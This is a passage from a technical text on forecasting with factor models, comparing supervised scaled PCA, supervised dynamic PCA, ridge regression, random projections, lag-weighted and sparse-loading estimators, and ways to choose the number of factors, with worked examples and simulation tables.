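Under nearly the same assumptions as for supervised PCA, they prove that the forecast converges to the infeasible best forecast and that the factor estimates converge at the same rate as without scaling. Any advantage over supervised PCA must therefore come from smaller constants and appear only in finite samples.

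Hounyo and Li give two reasons to expect one. They argue that scaling makes the selection more accurate, because it enlarges the relevant predictors and shrinks the others before the selection starts. It also gives the less noisy predictors more weight in the principal component, as in the example with loadings of 0.9 and 0.3. In their theory, as in that example, scaling can do harm when the noise is equal across predictors.

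### When scaling misleads the selection

The argument about selection does not hold in the first round. For a standardized predictor, the slope equals the covariance with the target, so scaling squares that covariance. Covariances of 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.64 and 0.01. The ratio between them grows, but their order stays the same, so the same predictors are selected. (Adjusting the target for its own past can cause small differences.) If the predictors have not been standardized, scaling makes the covariance ranking the same as a ranking by correlation, which Giglio and colleagues already recommend.

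In later rounds, scaling can make the selection worse, because the slopes still refer to the original target. Take the earlier example of home and foreign demand, with 1,000 factory series and 1,000 shipping series. The shipping series look useless in the first round, but the second round needs them. With 60 months of data:

| Typical covariance with the remaining target, round 2 | Without scaling | With scaling |
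|---|---|---|
| Shipping series (useful) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Factory series (now only noise) | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Scaling multiplies the factory series by about a third and the shipping series by a slope of about 0.09 that arises by chance. Without scaling, the useful series stand out more clearly as the sample grows, but with scaling both numbers in the last column shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so more data do not separate them. By a rough calculation, a forecaster who keeps 1,000 predictors in this round would include about 400 factory series with scaling and about 20 without it.

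The theory does not seem to rule this out. Hounyo and Li require the slopes to stay below a fixed limit but not to stay away from zero, and a factor that shows up mainly in series with vanishing slopes is no longer strong in the scaled panel.

Selecting by correlation, which they also allow, solves part of the problem, since multiplying a series by a constant does not change its correlation with the target. But the shipping series would still enter the principal component with random weights, making the estimated factor about as noisy as if only a third of those series were available. Recomputing the slopes in each round against what remains of the target would avoid both problems.

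### Predictors that lead the target

Scaled PCA scales each predictor by its slope in a regression of the target on the predictor's value in a single month. If a series takes two extra months to affect the target and is not persistent, this slope is about zero, and scaled PCA nearly discards the series.

Gao and Tsay (2023), in *Supervised Dynamic PCA*, change the first step to allow for this:

1. Regress the target on each predictor and its own recent values, choosing the number of lags separately for each predictor with a criterion such as Akaike's, which penalizes extra coefficients.
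2. Replace each predictor with the fitted values from its regression.
3. Take the principal components of these N fitted series.
4. Regress the target on the components and, if useful, on their lags. A LASSO can choose which of these to keep.

With no lags in any step, the method is scaled PCA. The components also differ by forecast horizon, since a series that predicts inflation next month may not predict it next year. Gao and Tsay prove that their estimates are consistent and give conditions under which their forecasts beat those of ordinary PCA. In their simulations, the method also outperformed most existing methods based on ordinary PCA.

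Lags give a useless predictor more chances to fit the target. With T months of data and q values of the predictor in the regression, counting the current value and its lags, the fitted series typically explains a share q/T of the target's variance by chance. With 60 months, this share is 1.7 percent for the current value alone and 5 percent with two lags added. Lags are worth including only if some predictors lead the target, and the criterion for choosing them has to be strict.

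### Monthly predictors of a quarterly target

GDP is a quarterly series, but most predictors are monthly. Averaging the predictors over each quarter would throw away information about timing, while giving each month its own coefficient would add many coefficients. Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression uses a weighted average of recent months whose weights follow a curve with only a few parameters. A common choice gives the value from j months ago the weight

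$$b_j=\frac{\exp(\theta_1 j+\theta_2 j^2)}{\sum_{k=0}^{J}\exp(\theta_1 k+\theta_2 k^2)}.$$

Hounyo and Li's simulations use 12 months with $\theta_1=0.0007$ and $\theta_2=-0.05$. These values give the latest month 22 percent of the weight and the latest six months together 93 percent.

Their mixed-frequency version of supervised scaled PCA computes each slope from quarterly averages weighted in this way, then multiplies the monthly series by that slope and extracts monthly factors. It then regresses the quarterly target on averages of each factor over the months, estimating the coefficients and the lag weights together by nonlinear least squares.

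With 60 quarters, the loadings come from 180 months of data, but each slope is still estimated from 60 outcomes, so slopes that arise by chance are no smaller than before. Estimating the lag weights also requires $\sqrt{T}/(qN)$ to go to zero, with T in quarters, because noise in the factors would otherwise bias the weights. This condition is easy to satisfy in practice. With 60 quarters and 100 selected predictors, the ratio is 0.08.

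### Simulations of the combined method

Hounyo and Li simulated a quarterly target and monthly predictors driven by three factors, one of which is strong but irrelevant to the target. The target depends on one or both of the other factors, its own past, and a shock with variance one. The factor that is sometimes weak follows Giglio and colleagues' design. About 100 predictors are exposed to it, out of 200 when it is strong and 2,000 when it is weak. They chose the settings by cross-validation, and the table reports the squared errors of one-quarter-ahead forecasts, averaged over 1,000 simulations.

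| Relevant factors | Quarters | True factors known | PCR | PLS | Scaled PCA | Supervised PCA | Supervised scaled PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong | 30 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Two strong | 60 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| One strong, one weak | 30 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| One strong, one weak | 60 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
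| One weak | 30 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| One weak | 60 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The sizes of the errors are hard to interpret. The shock has variance one, so no forecast can have an average squared error below 1, yet most of these are lower. Some errors also rise as the sample gets longer, even when the true factors are known. The figures are probably on a different scale or partly measure in-sample fit, so they are more useful for ranking the methods than for judging how well any of them forecasts.

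Supervised scaled PCA has the lowest error of the feasible methods in every row and in the forecasts four quarters ahead. Its advantage over supervised PCA is about 2 percent with two strong factors and 30 quarters, and 8 percent when the only relevant factor is weak. Since scaling hardly affects the first round of selection, the gain probably comes mostly from the weights within the selected subset. The design favors such weights because the loadings are drawn from a normal distribution, so many of the 100 exposed predictors respond only slightly. Scaled PCA and supervised PCA have about the same error with 60 quarters when one factor is weak.

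Hounyo and Li also tried boosting, which builds a forecast in many small steps by repeatedly fitting the part of the target not yet explained. They write that boosting the factors from supervised scaled PCA brings further gains, but in this comparison 50 steps of boosting increased the error of every method they applied it to, in every design and at both horizons.

### What each method does to a useless predictor

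This table shows typical sizes of the weights, relative to a weight of 1 for a useful predictor. They are for the panel with 60 months of data and 2,000 predictors, 100 of them useful, when the target equals the factor.

| Method | Treatment of a useless predictor | Typical weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| PCR | Keep | 0.13 |
| PLS | Shrink by its covariance with the target | 0.13 |
| Scaled PCA | Shrink by its slope, which counts twice | 0.01 |
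| Supervised dynamic PCA, two lags | Shrink, but less with more lags | 0.03 on each of three monthly values |
| Supervised PCA | Drop, unless chance makes it look useful | 0 |
| Supervised scaled PCA | Shrink, then drop | 0 |

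## Alternatives to supervised factor extraction

A supervised method has to extract new factors for every target, and noise in the target can distort the factors. Other methods handle weak factors without using the target to choose predictors or components. Ridge regression and random projections relate the target to all the predictors at once, without extracting factors. Temporally weighted principal components use the persistence of factors over time, and sparse-loading estimators set small loadings to zero.

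### Ridge regression and random projections

Ridge regression adds a penalty to OLS. It chooses the coefficients b that minimize

$$\sum_t \left(y_{t+h}-b'x_t\right)^2 + P\sum_i b_i^2,$$

where P sets the size of the penalty. The solution is unique even when there are more predictors than months. The result is the same as regressing the target on every principal component and then multiplying each component's contribution by s/(s + P), where s is the component's sum of squares over the sample. PCR multiplies each contribution by one or zero.

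The difference matters when a weak factor is close in strength to the noise. In the earlier panel of 122 series and 671 months, one factor moves every series and a local factor moves 11 of them. The last column assumes a penalty of twice the number of months.

| Component | Variance | Share kept by PCR with one component | Share kept by ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong factor | 31 | 100% | 94% |
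| Local factor | 3.4 | 0% | 63% |
| Largest noise component | 1.5 | 0% | 43% |

Ridge never drops the local factor entirely, but it also keeps a good part of the noise.

Random projections get a similar result by a different route:

1. Form k weighted sums of the predictors, drawing every weight at random from a standard normal distribution.
2. Regress the target on the k sums, and forecast from the latest data.
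3. Repeat with new random weights many times, and average the forecasts.

Components with a large variance show up in most of the random sums, so the average forecast keeps most of each large component and only a little of each small one. In *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, Boot and Keijsers show that k plays the same role as NT/P in ridge regression. In their simulations, the two methods were equally accurate.

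Both methods help when a relevant factor ranks too low. In the earlier example with loadings of 0.6 and 0.3, PCR with one component misses the relevant factor, while ridge with the same penalty as above keeps about 85 percent of it. The forecaster doesn't have to choose the number of factors. Ridge can also use information in the idiosyncratic components, which factor forecasts discard. According to Boot and Keijsers, He (2023) showed that ridge is optimal in a version of the model where these components have random effects on the target.

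The forecaster gives up the factors themselves, so there is nothing to plot or interpret. Nor does ridge fix the dilution that useless predictors cause. In the panel of 2,000 predictors and 60 months, where 100 predictors respond to the factor and the noise is uniform, the ridge forecast's share of its proper size is

$$\frac{T\lambda}{T\lambda+N+P}=\frac{6{,}000}{8{,}000+P}.$$

The 1,900 useless predictors shrink the forecast exactly as a penalty of 1,900 on the useful ones would. Even with almost no penalty, ridge reaches only 75 percent, the same as PCR.

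### The same condition, often a slower rate

Boot and Keijsers assume that all factors have the same strength α. They prove that PCR, ridge and random projections are then consistent under the same conditions. If the noise is independent over time, the only condition is that N/(Tλ) goes to zero. If the noise is correlated over time, their proof also requires α to exceed 1 − 2γ/3 when T grows like $N^{\gamma}$. This threshold is 1/3 when N and T grow in proportion and 2/3 when T grows like the square root of N.

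The rates differ because of the choice of k. With independent noise, ridge loses a share of each factor of order $N^{1-\alpha}/k$, and keeps a share of each noise component of order k/min(N, T). A larger k reduces the first error and increases the second. At the best k, both errors are of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{N^{1-\alpha}}{\min(N,T)}}.$$

If the panel has at least as many months as predictors, this error is $1/N^{\alpha/2}$, which is part of PCR's rate, so ridge's rate is no worse than PCR's. With fewer months than predictors, the error is $\sqrt{N/(T\lambda)}$, which can be much larger than PCR's. The values in the table are calculated from the formulas without their constants.

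| Panel | Strength α | PCR | Ridge and random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 predictors, 671 months | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 predictors, 60 months | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The PCR column includes a term of order N/(Tλ) for the shrinkage of fixed-weight forecasts. Boot and Keijsers analyze a fixed-weight forecast, but their PCR rate seems to omit this shrinkage.

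When the noise is correlated over time, ridge converges more slowly than PCR for any weak factor, even if N and T are similar. With 100 predictors, 100 months and a factor strength of 0.7, the rate formulas give 0.20 for PCR and 0.28 for ridge, where a smaller value means faster convergence.

These rates are upper bounds, and ridge can do better. In the panel of 2,000 predictors with uniform noise, a rough calculation shows that ridge with almost no penalty forecasts nearly as well as PCR. It fits the target's past shocks perfectly, but this raises the squared forecast error by only about 3 percent of the shocks' variance, because the fit is spread over many small coefficients.

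In simulations with independent noise and equal numbers of predictors and months, from 100 to 500, PCR was always the most accurate, and its advantage grew as the loadings became weaker. Boot and Keijsers then gave the noise a month-to-month correlation of 0.7. PCR became much less accurate in small samples with weak factors, while ridge and random projections hardly changed. Correlated noise can produce a component larger than the second factor, so a forecaster who keeps exactly two components discards that factor. Allowing PCR extra components recovered most of the lost accuracy, though ridge was still more accurate in the smallest samples. Boot and Keijsers chose the best k with hindsight, which makes ridge and random projections look better than they would in practice. The factors in this design are weak because every loading is small, so selecting predictors would not help.

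### Weighting pairs of months

Lyu and Yuan attribute the failure of principal components to a bias. Ordinary PCA starts from the covariances between predictors in the same month, which combine the factor's contribution with the covariances of the noise. Using more months reduces the sampling error but does not remove the noise covariances. If the noise has the same variance in every predictor and is uncorrelated across them, it does not change the directions of the components. Otherwise it shifts them away from the factors, and the shift is much larger when a factor is weak.

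Suppose 11 credit series each load 0.5 on a factor whose month-to-month correlation is 0.9. Five unrelated price series have measurement errors that are correlated at 0.8 across the series but independent from month to month.

| Group of series | Component's variance, same month | The same measure, one month apart |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Prices | 4.2 | 0 |

The first components from ordinary PCA capture measurement errors, no matter how long the sample is. Comparing each series with the previous month's values of the other series removes these errors and keeps most of the credit factor.

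Lyu and Yuan generalize this idea by replacing the usual sum over months with

$$\sum_{s,t} Q_{st}\,x_s x_t',$$

where $Q_{st}$ is the weight on the pair of months s and t. Ordinary PCA gives weight only to pairs in which s and t are the same month. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the weights, for example equal weights on all pairs of neighboring months and zero on the rest.
2. Compute the weighted sum and take its leading eigenvectors, one for each factor.
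3. Project the predictors onto these eigenvectors, and run an ordinary principal component analysis on the result to get the loadings and factors.

For factors that change smoothly, the forecaster can spread the weight over several lags. If the factor were known, a very effective weight for a pair of months would be the product of the factor's values in those months. If the target's later values replace the factor's values in this product, the leading eigenvector equals the weights of the first PLS factor. PLS therefore uses information from the target, while lag weighting uses the factor's persistence.

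Lyu and Yuan choose among lags by hiding random entries in the data and keeping the weights that best predict the hidden entries. They prove that this procedure selects certain good weights over certain bad ones, but not that it finds the best weights.

### Which weak factors the weights recover

When the method uses neighboring-month weights, the factors are persistent and the noise is independent over time, the estimated loadings are consistent, up to mixing of the factors, if λ is large relative to both N/T and $\sqrt{N/T}$. With 122 predictors and 671 months, these ratios are 0.18 and 0.43. λ does not have to grow, so the method can recover the loadings of an extremely weak factor when the sample is long.

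The weights help much less in a wide panel. With 2,000 predictors and 60 months, N/T is about 33, so the strength of a factor that moves 100 predictors with unit loadings is only about three times the threshold. This is the same comparison as the ratio N/(Tλ). No choice of lags makes up for having too few months.

The method also improves the factor estimates less than the loading estimates. Its squared error for the factor series remains of order 1/λ, as in ordinary PCA, because each month's estimate is still an average over that month's predictors. Forecasting requires the factor's latest value, so an extremely weak factor remains hard to use. Lyu and Yuan advise against keeping arbitrarily weak factors, since including a factor smaller than the estimation noise can increase variance more than it reduces bias.

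The noise must also be less persistent than the factors. If the month-to-month correlation is 0.9 for the factors and 0.18 for the noise, neighboring-month weights reduce the bias to a fifth of its size under ordinary PCA. If the two correlations are equal, the weights do not reduce the bias. The method would help little with a factor in stock returns, which barely persist from month to month.

Lyu and Yuan simulated 100 predictors and three factors with a persistence of 0.9. Each factor contributed a variance of about 144 to its component, while three patterns in the noise had variances of 220. As the sample grew from 120 to 560 months, the errors of ordinary PCA stayed large, while the weighted version's errors were smaller and generally declined. The simulation was designed to make ordinary PCA fail, so it demonstrates the bias but not how often the bias matters in real panels.

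The forecaster gets the same factors for every target, with no risk of fitting any target's noise. But a persistent irrelevant factor may still rank above the relevant one, so the forecaster has to keep enough components to include both.

### Sparse loadings

Another way to deal with a factor that moves few predictors is to assume that its loadings on the others are exactly zero. Uematsu and Yamagata (2021), in *Estimation of Sparsity-Induced Weak Factor Models*, let factor k move $N^{\alpha_k}$ of the N predictors, so the number can differ across factors. They found signs of this pattern in 131 monthly US series from 1982 to 2001. The second principal component explained less than 1 percent of the variance of 79 series, but ordinary PCA still gave those series sizable loadings.

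Their estimator, sparse orthogonal factor regression (SOFAR), chooses the factors F and loadings B to minimize

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,t}\left(x_{it}-b_i'f_t\right)^2+\eta\sum_{i,k}|b_{ik}|.$$

The factors must be uncorrelated with variance one, and the loadings of different factors must be orthogonal. Setting η = 0 gives ordinary PCA, while a positive η sets small loadings to zero, as in the LASSO. An adaptive version divides the penalty on each loading by the size of a first estimate, so it penalizes small loadings more. Uematsu and Yamagata prove that with enough data this version finds exactly which loadings are zero. In *Inference in Sparsity-Induced Weak Factor Models*, Uematsu and Yamagata (2022) also test each loading while limiting the share of false discoveries.

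In the panel of 2,000 predictors and 60 months, useless predictors have estimated loadings of about 0.13 by chance. Leaving out constants, the penalty in the theory shrinks every loading toward zero by 0.36 and sets smaller loadings to zero. Only about 11 of the 1,900 useless predictors would then keep a nonzero loading, and the forecast would rise from 75 to about 97 percent of its proper size. Using the target to select predictors works about as well when the target follows the factor closely, but it keeps many useless predictors when the target is noisy. Noise in the target doesn't affect the sparse estimator, which doesn't use the target.

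It would also keep the shipping series from the earlier example, which one round of selection drops.

Uematsu and Yamagata's simulations show how useless predictors affect each method. The simulations have two factors, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, and 100 periods. The entries measure the error in the estimated factors.

| Predictors | Adaptive SOFAR | Ordinary PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 21.8 |
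| 200 | 10.4 | 19.5 |
| 500 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 20.1 |

SOFAR becomes more accurate with a larger panel, but ordinary PCA does not. With 1,000 predictors and 1,000 periods, the error is 3.6 for SOFAR and 4.5 for PCA, so sparsity helps most when the history is short. The design favors SOFAR because the loadings outside each factor's group start as zeros.

SOFAR's theoretical advantage over ordinary PCA is harder to judge. Uematsu and Yamagata's bounds cover factor strengths down to 1/3 for SOFAR, but only those above 1/2 for ordinary PCA. Since Choi and Yuan proved that ordinary PCA can be consistent for much weaker factors, part of that gap comes from the method of proof.

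### Where sparsity fails

The sparse estimators assume that no factor has small loadings on many predictors. If a factor has a loading of 0.15 on all 122 series, setting small loadings to zero discards most of the information about it, just as selecting predictors does. Ridge regression suits this kind of factor better.

The orthogonality condition is another restriction, and the earlier panel with growth and credit factors violates it. *Sparse factor models of high dimension* (2023) reports that SOFAR becomes much less accurate as the sparsest true loadings move away from orthogonality. This matters most to a forecaster who wants to interpret the factors, because mixing them does not by itself change the forecast.

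Sparse estimators also take longer to compute and require a search for η. Wei and Zhang propose screening ordinary loadings as a way to get zeros with less computation.

The target can still provide information that the predictors lack. In the earlier panel, where a factor moves only five of 2,000 predictors, using the target to select predictors could find those five. Principal components miss that factor, so they do not give a useful first estimate for adaptive SOFAR.

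## Choosing the number of factors and the tuning parameters

The forecaster chooses the number of factors in PCR, PLS and scaled PCA, and the number of proxies in the 3PRF, which amounts to the same thing. Supervised PCA also requires choosing how many predictors to keep in each round. In theory it stops when the covariances fall below a cutoff, but Giglio and colleagues suggest setting the number of factors directly, because that number is easier to interpret and a scree plot gives a rough range for it.

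An extra factor does more harm with PLS than with principal components. Either one adds one coefficient to the forecasting regression, but the PLS factor's N weights have already been fitted to the target.

### How supervision fits noise

The clearest case is the panel with no factors mentioned earlier, where the right forecast is zero but the forecaster keeps one factor anyway. Giglio and colleagues prove that the PCR forecast is then at most of order $1/(\sqrt N+\sqrt T)$, while the PLS forecast is at least of order

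$$\frac{N^{3/2}\,T^{1/2}}{N^2+T^2}.$$

If N and T grow in proportion, only the first goes to zero.

A rough calculation with 100 predictors, 100 months and variances of one shows why:

1. PLS weights each predictor by its chance covariance with the target.
2. In any past month, the month's own noise multiplies itself, as in the earlier examples, which adds about 100 times that month's outcome to the factor. The other 99 months add noise with a standard deviation of about 100.
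3. About half of the factor's past variance is therefore the outcome itself, and the in-sample R² is about 50 percent.
4. In the latest month only the noise remains. The regression coefficient is about 1/200, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it should be zero.

In general, the in-sample R² is about N/(N+T), and the useless forecast adds about NT/(N+T)² of the target's variance to the squared error.

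| Predictors | Months | In-sample R² of one PLS factor | Added squared error, as a share of the target's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 122 | 240 | 34% | 22% |
| 122 | 671 | 15% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 60 | 97% | 3% |

One principal component adds less than 0.3 percent in every row. In-sample fit is a poor guide to the harm done to the forecast. In the widest panel, PLS fits the past almost perfectly, but it does so with 2,000 small weights whose contributions mostly cancel in a new month.

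These numbers also show why standard information criteria fail for PLS. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of ln T for each coefficient, which is 6.5 with 671 months. The pure-noise factor in the third row improves the fit term by about 112, so BIC would keep it. Ahn and Bae tried BIC on 12-month forecasts of 144 US series, measuring accuracy by the out-of-sample R², the reduction in mean squared error relative to forecasting the historical mean. The median was −79 percent when BIC chose the number of PLS factors and 35 percent with a single PLS factor throughout. When BIC chose the number of principal components, which do not use the target, the median was 34 percent.

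### The best number of PLS factors

The number of PLS factors needed depends, as explained earlier, on whether the relevant factors differ in strength. To count them, Ahn and Bae first scale the factors so that their loadings are equally large on average. The forecaster then needs one PLS factor for each different variance among the relevant factors. (These variances are the limits of the leading eigenvalues of the predictors' covariance matrix, divided by N.)

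Suppose five factors have variances 3, 3, 5, 5 and 7, and the target depends on one factor of each size. PCR needs five components, but PLS needs only three factors. In large samples, a fourth and fifth PLS factor do no harm, but a sixth could fit only chance correlation. Ahn and Bae prove that when every factor is relevant and has its own variance, using one PLS factor too many makes the forecast inconsistent unless there are far more months than predictors. They assume throughout that all factors are strong.

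Extra factors do more harm in finite samples than in theory. In their main simulation, with 100 predictors, 100 periods and four factors, two PLS factors should be enough in theory, and a third and fourth should be harmless. The out-of-sample R² did peak at two PLS factors, but it fell with each one added after that. With ten, it was 18 percent, while the in-sample R² had reached 90 percent.

The next table gives the out-of-sample R² for targets that are harder or easier to forecast, using the five-factor example above, again with 100 predictors and 100 periods.

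| Share of the target that the factors explain | 1 PLS factor | 2 | 3 | 6 | Number chosen by cross-validation | Average number chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.69 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.26 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 4.2 |

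Three factors, the number that theory recommends, never clearly beat two. One factor was best whenever the factors explained half or less of the target's variation, as is usual in economic forecasting. In another design where theory also recommends three PLS factors, three were best in every variant only with 10,000 predictors and 10,000 periods, or more than 800 years of monthly data. Even then, the R² typically rose only from about 0.73 to 0.74.

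The ratio of predictors to periods matters more than the size of the panel. With 100 predictors and 500 periods, close to the proportions of FRED-MD, the R² was 0.57 with one PLS factor and 0.60 or 0.61 with any number from two to six. With 1,000 predictors and 500 periods, the R² rose from 0.65 with one factor to 0.68 with two, then fell to 0.54 with six.

Cross-validation, which picks the number of factors that forecasts best on held-out data, did worse than a single PLS factor in four of the five rows of the table. Ahn and Bae's version forecasts each of the last 30 percent of periods from all the data before it. With 100 periods, that gives about 30 test forecasts, and a mean squared error from 30 normal errors has a standard error of about 26 percent of its size. Two forecasts of the same periods share much of that noise, but the differences in mean squared error between one, two and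 three factors are also small.

Cross-validation was most useful in a design where a single predictor carried information that the factors lacked. In the extreme case where that predictor's idiosyncratic component equaled the target's next shock, cross-validation chose close to the maximum of ten factors. Its R² was 0.88, compared with 0.60 for one factor.

### The same panel, three methods

Ahn and Bae conclude that a single PLS factor is a reasonable default, but this depends on their designs, in which the relevant factors are about as strong as the irrelevant ones. In the three-factor simulation by Giglio and colleagues, one PLS factor was the worst choice with 2,000 predictors and 60 months. This table gives the mean squared distance from the infeasible best forecast with 120 months.

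| Factors kept | PCR, 200 predictors | PLS, 200 | Supervised PCA, 200 | PCR, 2,000 predictors | PLS, 2,000 | Supervised PCA, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 1.08 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

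As with 60 months, PCR needs three components, and adding more barely changes its error. PLS does best with two factors, and using five in the smaller panel raises its error more than sixfold. Supervised PCA behaves like PCR in the smaller panel. In the larger panel, its error doubles between two and five factors, probably because the later factors contain more noise than signal.

The best number of factors therefore differs across methods, even on the same data. If three principal components work well, PLS may still need a different number.

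### Using too many principal components

Some recent theory supports the flat PCR columns. *Fixed-order PCA* (Liao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the number of components is fixed and at least as large as the true number of factors. It proves that the extra components have variances close to those of pure-noise components, spread their weights thinly over the predictors, and are nearly uncorrelated with the true factors. If $\lambda$ is the sum of squared loadings, the overlap with the true factors shrinks like $1/\lambda$, while the standard argument gives only $1/\sqrt\lambda$. Since the extra components do not displace the factors or share their signal, a regression that includes them mainly loses a few degrees of freedom.

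Their application is estimating a treatment effect while controlling for hidden factors. In simulations with 200 predictors and three factors, they computed a test statistic that should have a standard deviation of 1.

| Components kept | 100 periods | 400 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.25 | 8.62 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 1.28 | 1.05 |

The test is unreliable with one component too few, but including nine too many makes little difference. Extra components do not help when the factors are weak. When each factor affected only about 24 of the 200 predictors, with 400 periods, the standard deviation was 1.83 with three components and 1.82 with twelve.

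Liao and colleagues recommend keeping slightly more components than a selection criterion suggests. This advice needs some adjustment for forecasting, where missing a factor is less serious because it matters only if the factor is relevant to the target. Keeping too many can be more serious, because a forecast needs the factor's latest value, and a full-sample component that contains only noise can be very large in a volatile month. The theory also assumes that the noise is independent over time, and it does not cover panels with about as many predictors as periods.

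### How many predictors to keep

With supervised PCA, keeping every predictor is the same as PCR, which dilutes weak factors. Keeping very few selects the predictors whose noise happened to match the target's past, so the forecast overfits much as PLS does. Giglio and colleagues describe this trade-off without a formula, but we can roughly estimate its size using the earlier panel of 2,000 predictors and 60 months, where one factor moves 100 predictors, and assuming that the factor explains 10 percent of the target's variance.

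| Predictors kept | Useful ones among them | Forecast as a share of its proper size | Share of predictable variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 132% | 28% |
| 100 | 57 | 121% | 7% |
| 500 | 89 | 110% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 96 | 98% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 74% | 7% |

The calculation leaves out the sampling error of the regression coefficient, which affects every row about equally and is large because the target is so noisy.

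Keeping ten predictors is the worst choice even though all ten respond to the factor. Selection favors predictors whose noise lined up with past shocks to the target, which makes the regression coefficient too large. An average of only ten series is also noisy. Keeping 1,000 does well partly because overfitting and shrinkage happen to cancel. If the target followed the factor exactly, keeping 100 would be best. The noisier the target, the more predictors are worth keeping.

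### Cross-validation on time series

To set both numbers at once, Giglio and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Split the sample into three consecutive blocks. Random splits would put neighboring months, which resemble each other, on both sides.
2. For each combination of settings, estimate the model on two blocks and forecast the third. Do this three times, so that each block serves once as the test.
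3. Average the R² over the three test blocks and pick the combination with the highest average.
4. Re-estimate the model on the whole sample with those settings, and forecast.

Tuning both settings works reasonably well in the simulations. With 60 months and 2,000 predictors, supervised PCA had an error of 0.36 when both were tuned. When the number of factors was fixed in advance, the error was 0.29 with two factors, the best number, and 0.41 with three, the next best.

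The forecaster has to repeat every step that uses the target, including the selection of predictors, inside each pair of training blocks. In a panel of 60 months and 2,000 predictors that are pure noise, the ten highest correlations with the target are about 0.4 or more. If the forecaster selected those ten predictors using all 60 months, they would seem to forecast the held-out months as well.

A 12-month target needs a gap of about 12 months at each boundary between training and test data, because otherwise the outcomes on the two sides cover some of the same months.

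Two of the three tests also train on data from after the test block. This is legitimate because all the data precede the real forecast, but it can hide a change in the relation over time. Ahn and Bae's expanding window avoids this problem but leaves fewer test months.

Finally, each test uses only two-thirds of the sample for training. With 40 months instead of 60, the ratio N/(N0·T) in the panel above is 0.5 instead of 0.33, so the procedure chooses settings that suit a noisier problem than the one the forecaster faces.

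### A short tuning procedure

1. For PCR, start from the number of components that a selection criterion suggests and add two or three.
2. For PLS or the 3PRF, try one, two and three factors. Go further only if there are many more months than predictors, or if a few predictors may carry information of their own.
3. For supervised PCA, try one to five factors and a wide range of subset sizes, such as 50, 100, 200, 500 and the full panel. Including the full panel makes PCR one of the candidates.
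4. Compare the settings by cross-validation on consecutive blocks, with gaps. When two are nearly tied, take the one with fewer supervised factors.
5. Measure the gain over a simple benchmark on later data that played no part in the tuning.

Regressing the held-out outcomes on the forecasts helps diagnose forecast errors. A slope well below 1 means the forecasts are too large, and a slope above 1 means they are too small.

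| Symptom | Likely mistake | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls sharply when PCR gains one component | Too few components | Keep that component and one or two more |
| PLS fits the past better with each factor but forecasts worse | Too many PLS factors | Go back to one or two |
| One PLS factor forecasts much worse than two | A strong irrelevant factor in the first | Keep two, or try supervised PCA |
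| Slope well below 1, and the selected predictors change from block to block | Too few predictors kept | Keep more |
| Slope above 1, and supervised PCA forecasts like PCR | Too many predictors kept | Keep fewer |
| PCR results stay unstable however many components the forecaster adds | A weak factor, not a missing component | Use more months or fewer irrelevant predictors |

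## Putting an interval around the forecast

The forecast error combines an unforecastable shock with estimation error, which is the gap between the forecast and the infeasible best forecast that uses the true factors and coefficients. Most of the theory covers the estimation error, which is approximately normal because it averages over many months and predictors. An interval for the outcome must also account for the variance of the shock, and a normal interval is then right only if the shocks are roughly normal.

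### A consistent forecast that misses the factor

The supervised PCA forecast is consistent, but a valid interval also requires the forecast error divided by its standard error to be approximately standard normal. Giglio and colleagues give an example in which it is not. One factor moves $N_0$ predictors, and the target's coefficient on that factor is of order $1/\sqrt T$, about the size of the sampling error in a regression coefficient.

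Suppose there are 100 months of data and 2,000 predictors, 100 of which have a loading of 1 on the factor. All noise has variance 1, and the target is 0.3 times the factor plus a shock with variance 1. The useful predictors have a true covariance of 0.3 with the target, while the largest chance covariance among the other 1,900 is typically about 0.37. A cutoff high enough to exclude the chance covariances also excludes most of the useful predictors, so the algorithm usually stops before extracting any factors and the forecast is zero.

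Zero is a reasonable forecast in this example. It misses the infeasible best forecast by 0.3 times the factor, which adds about 9 percent to the squared error, and the gap vanishes as T grows because the coefficient shrinks too. But a 95 percent interval of the usual width around zero would never contain the infeasible best forecast. Someone who knew the factor would estimate its coefficient with a standard error of 0.1, so the forecast of zero is off by three standard errors in every sample. More data would not help, because the coefficient and the standard error shrink at the same rate.

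### Recovering every factor

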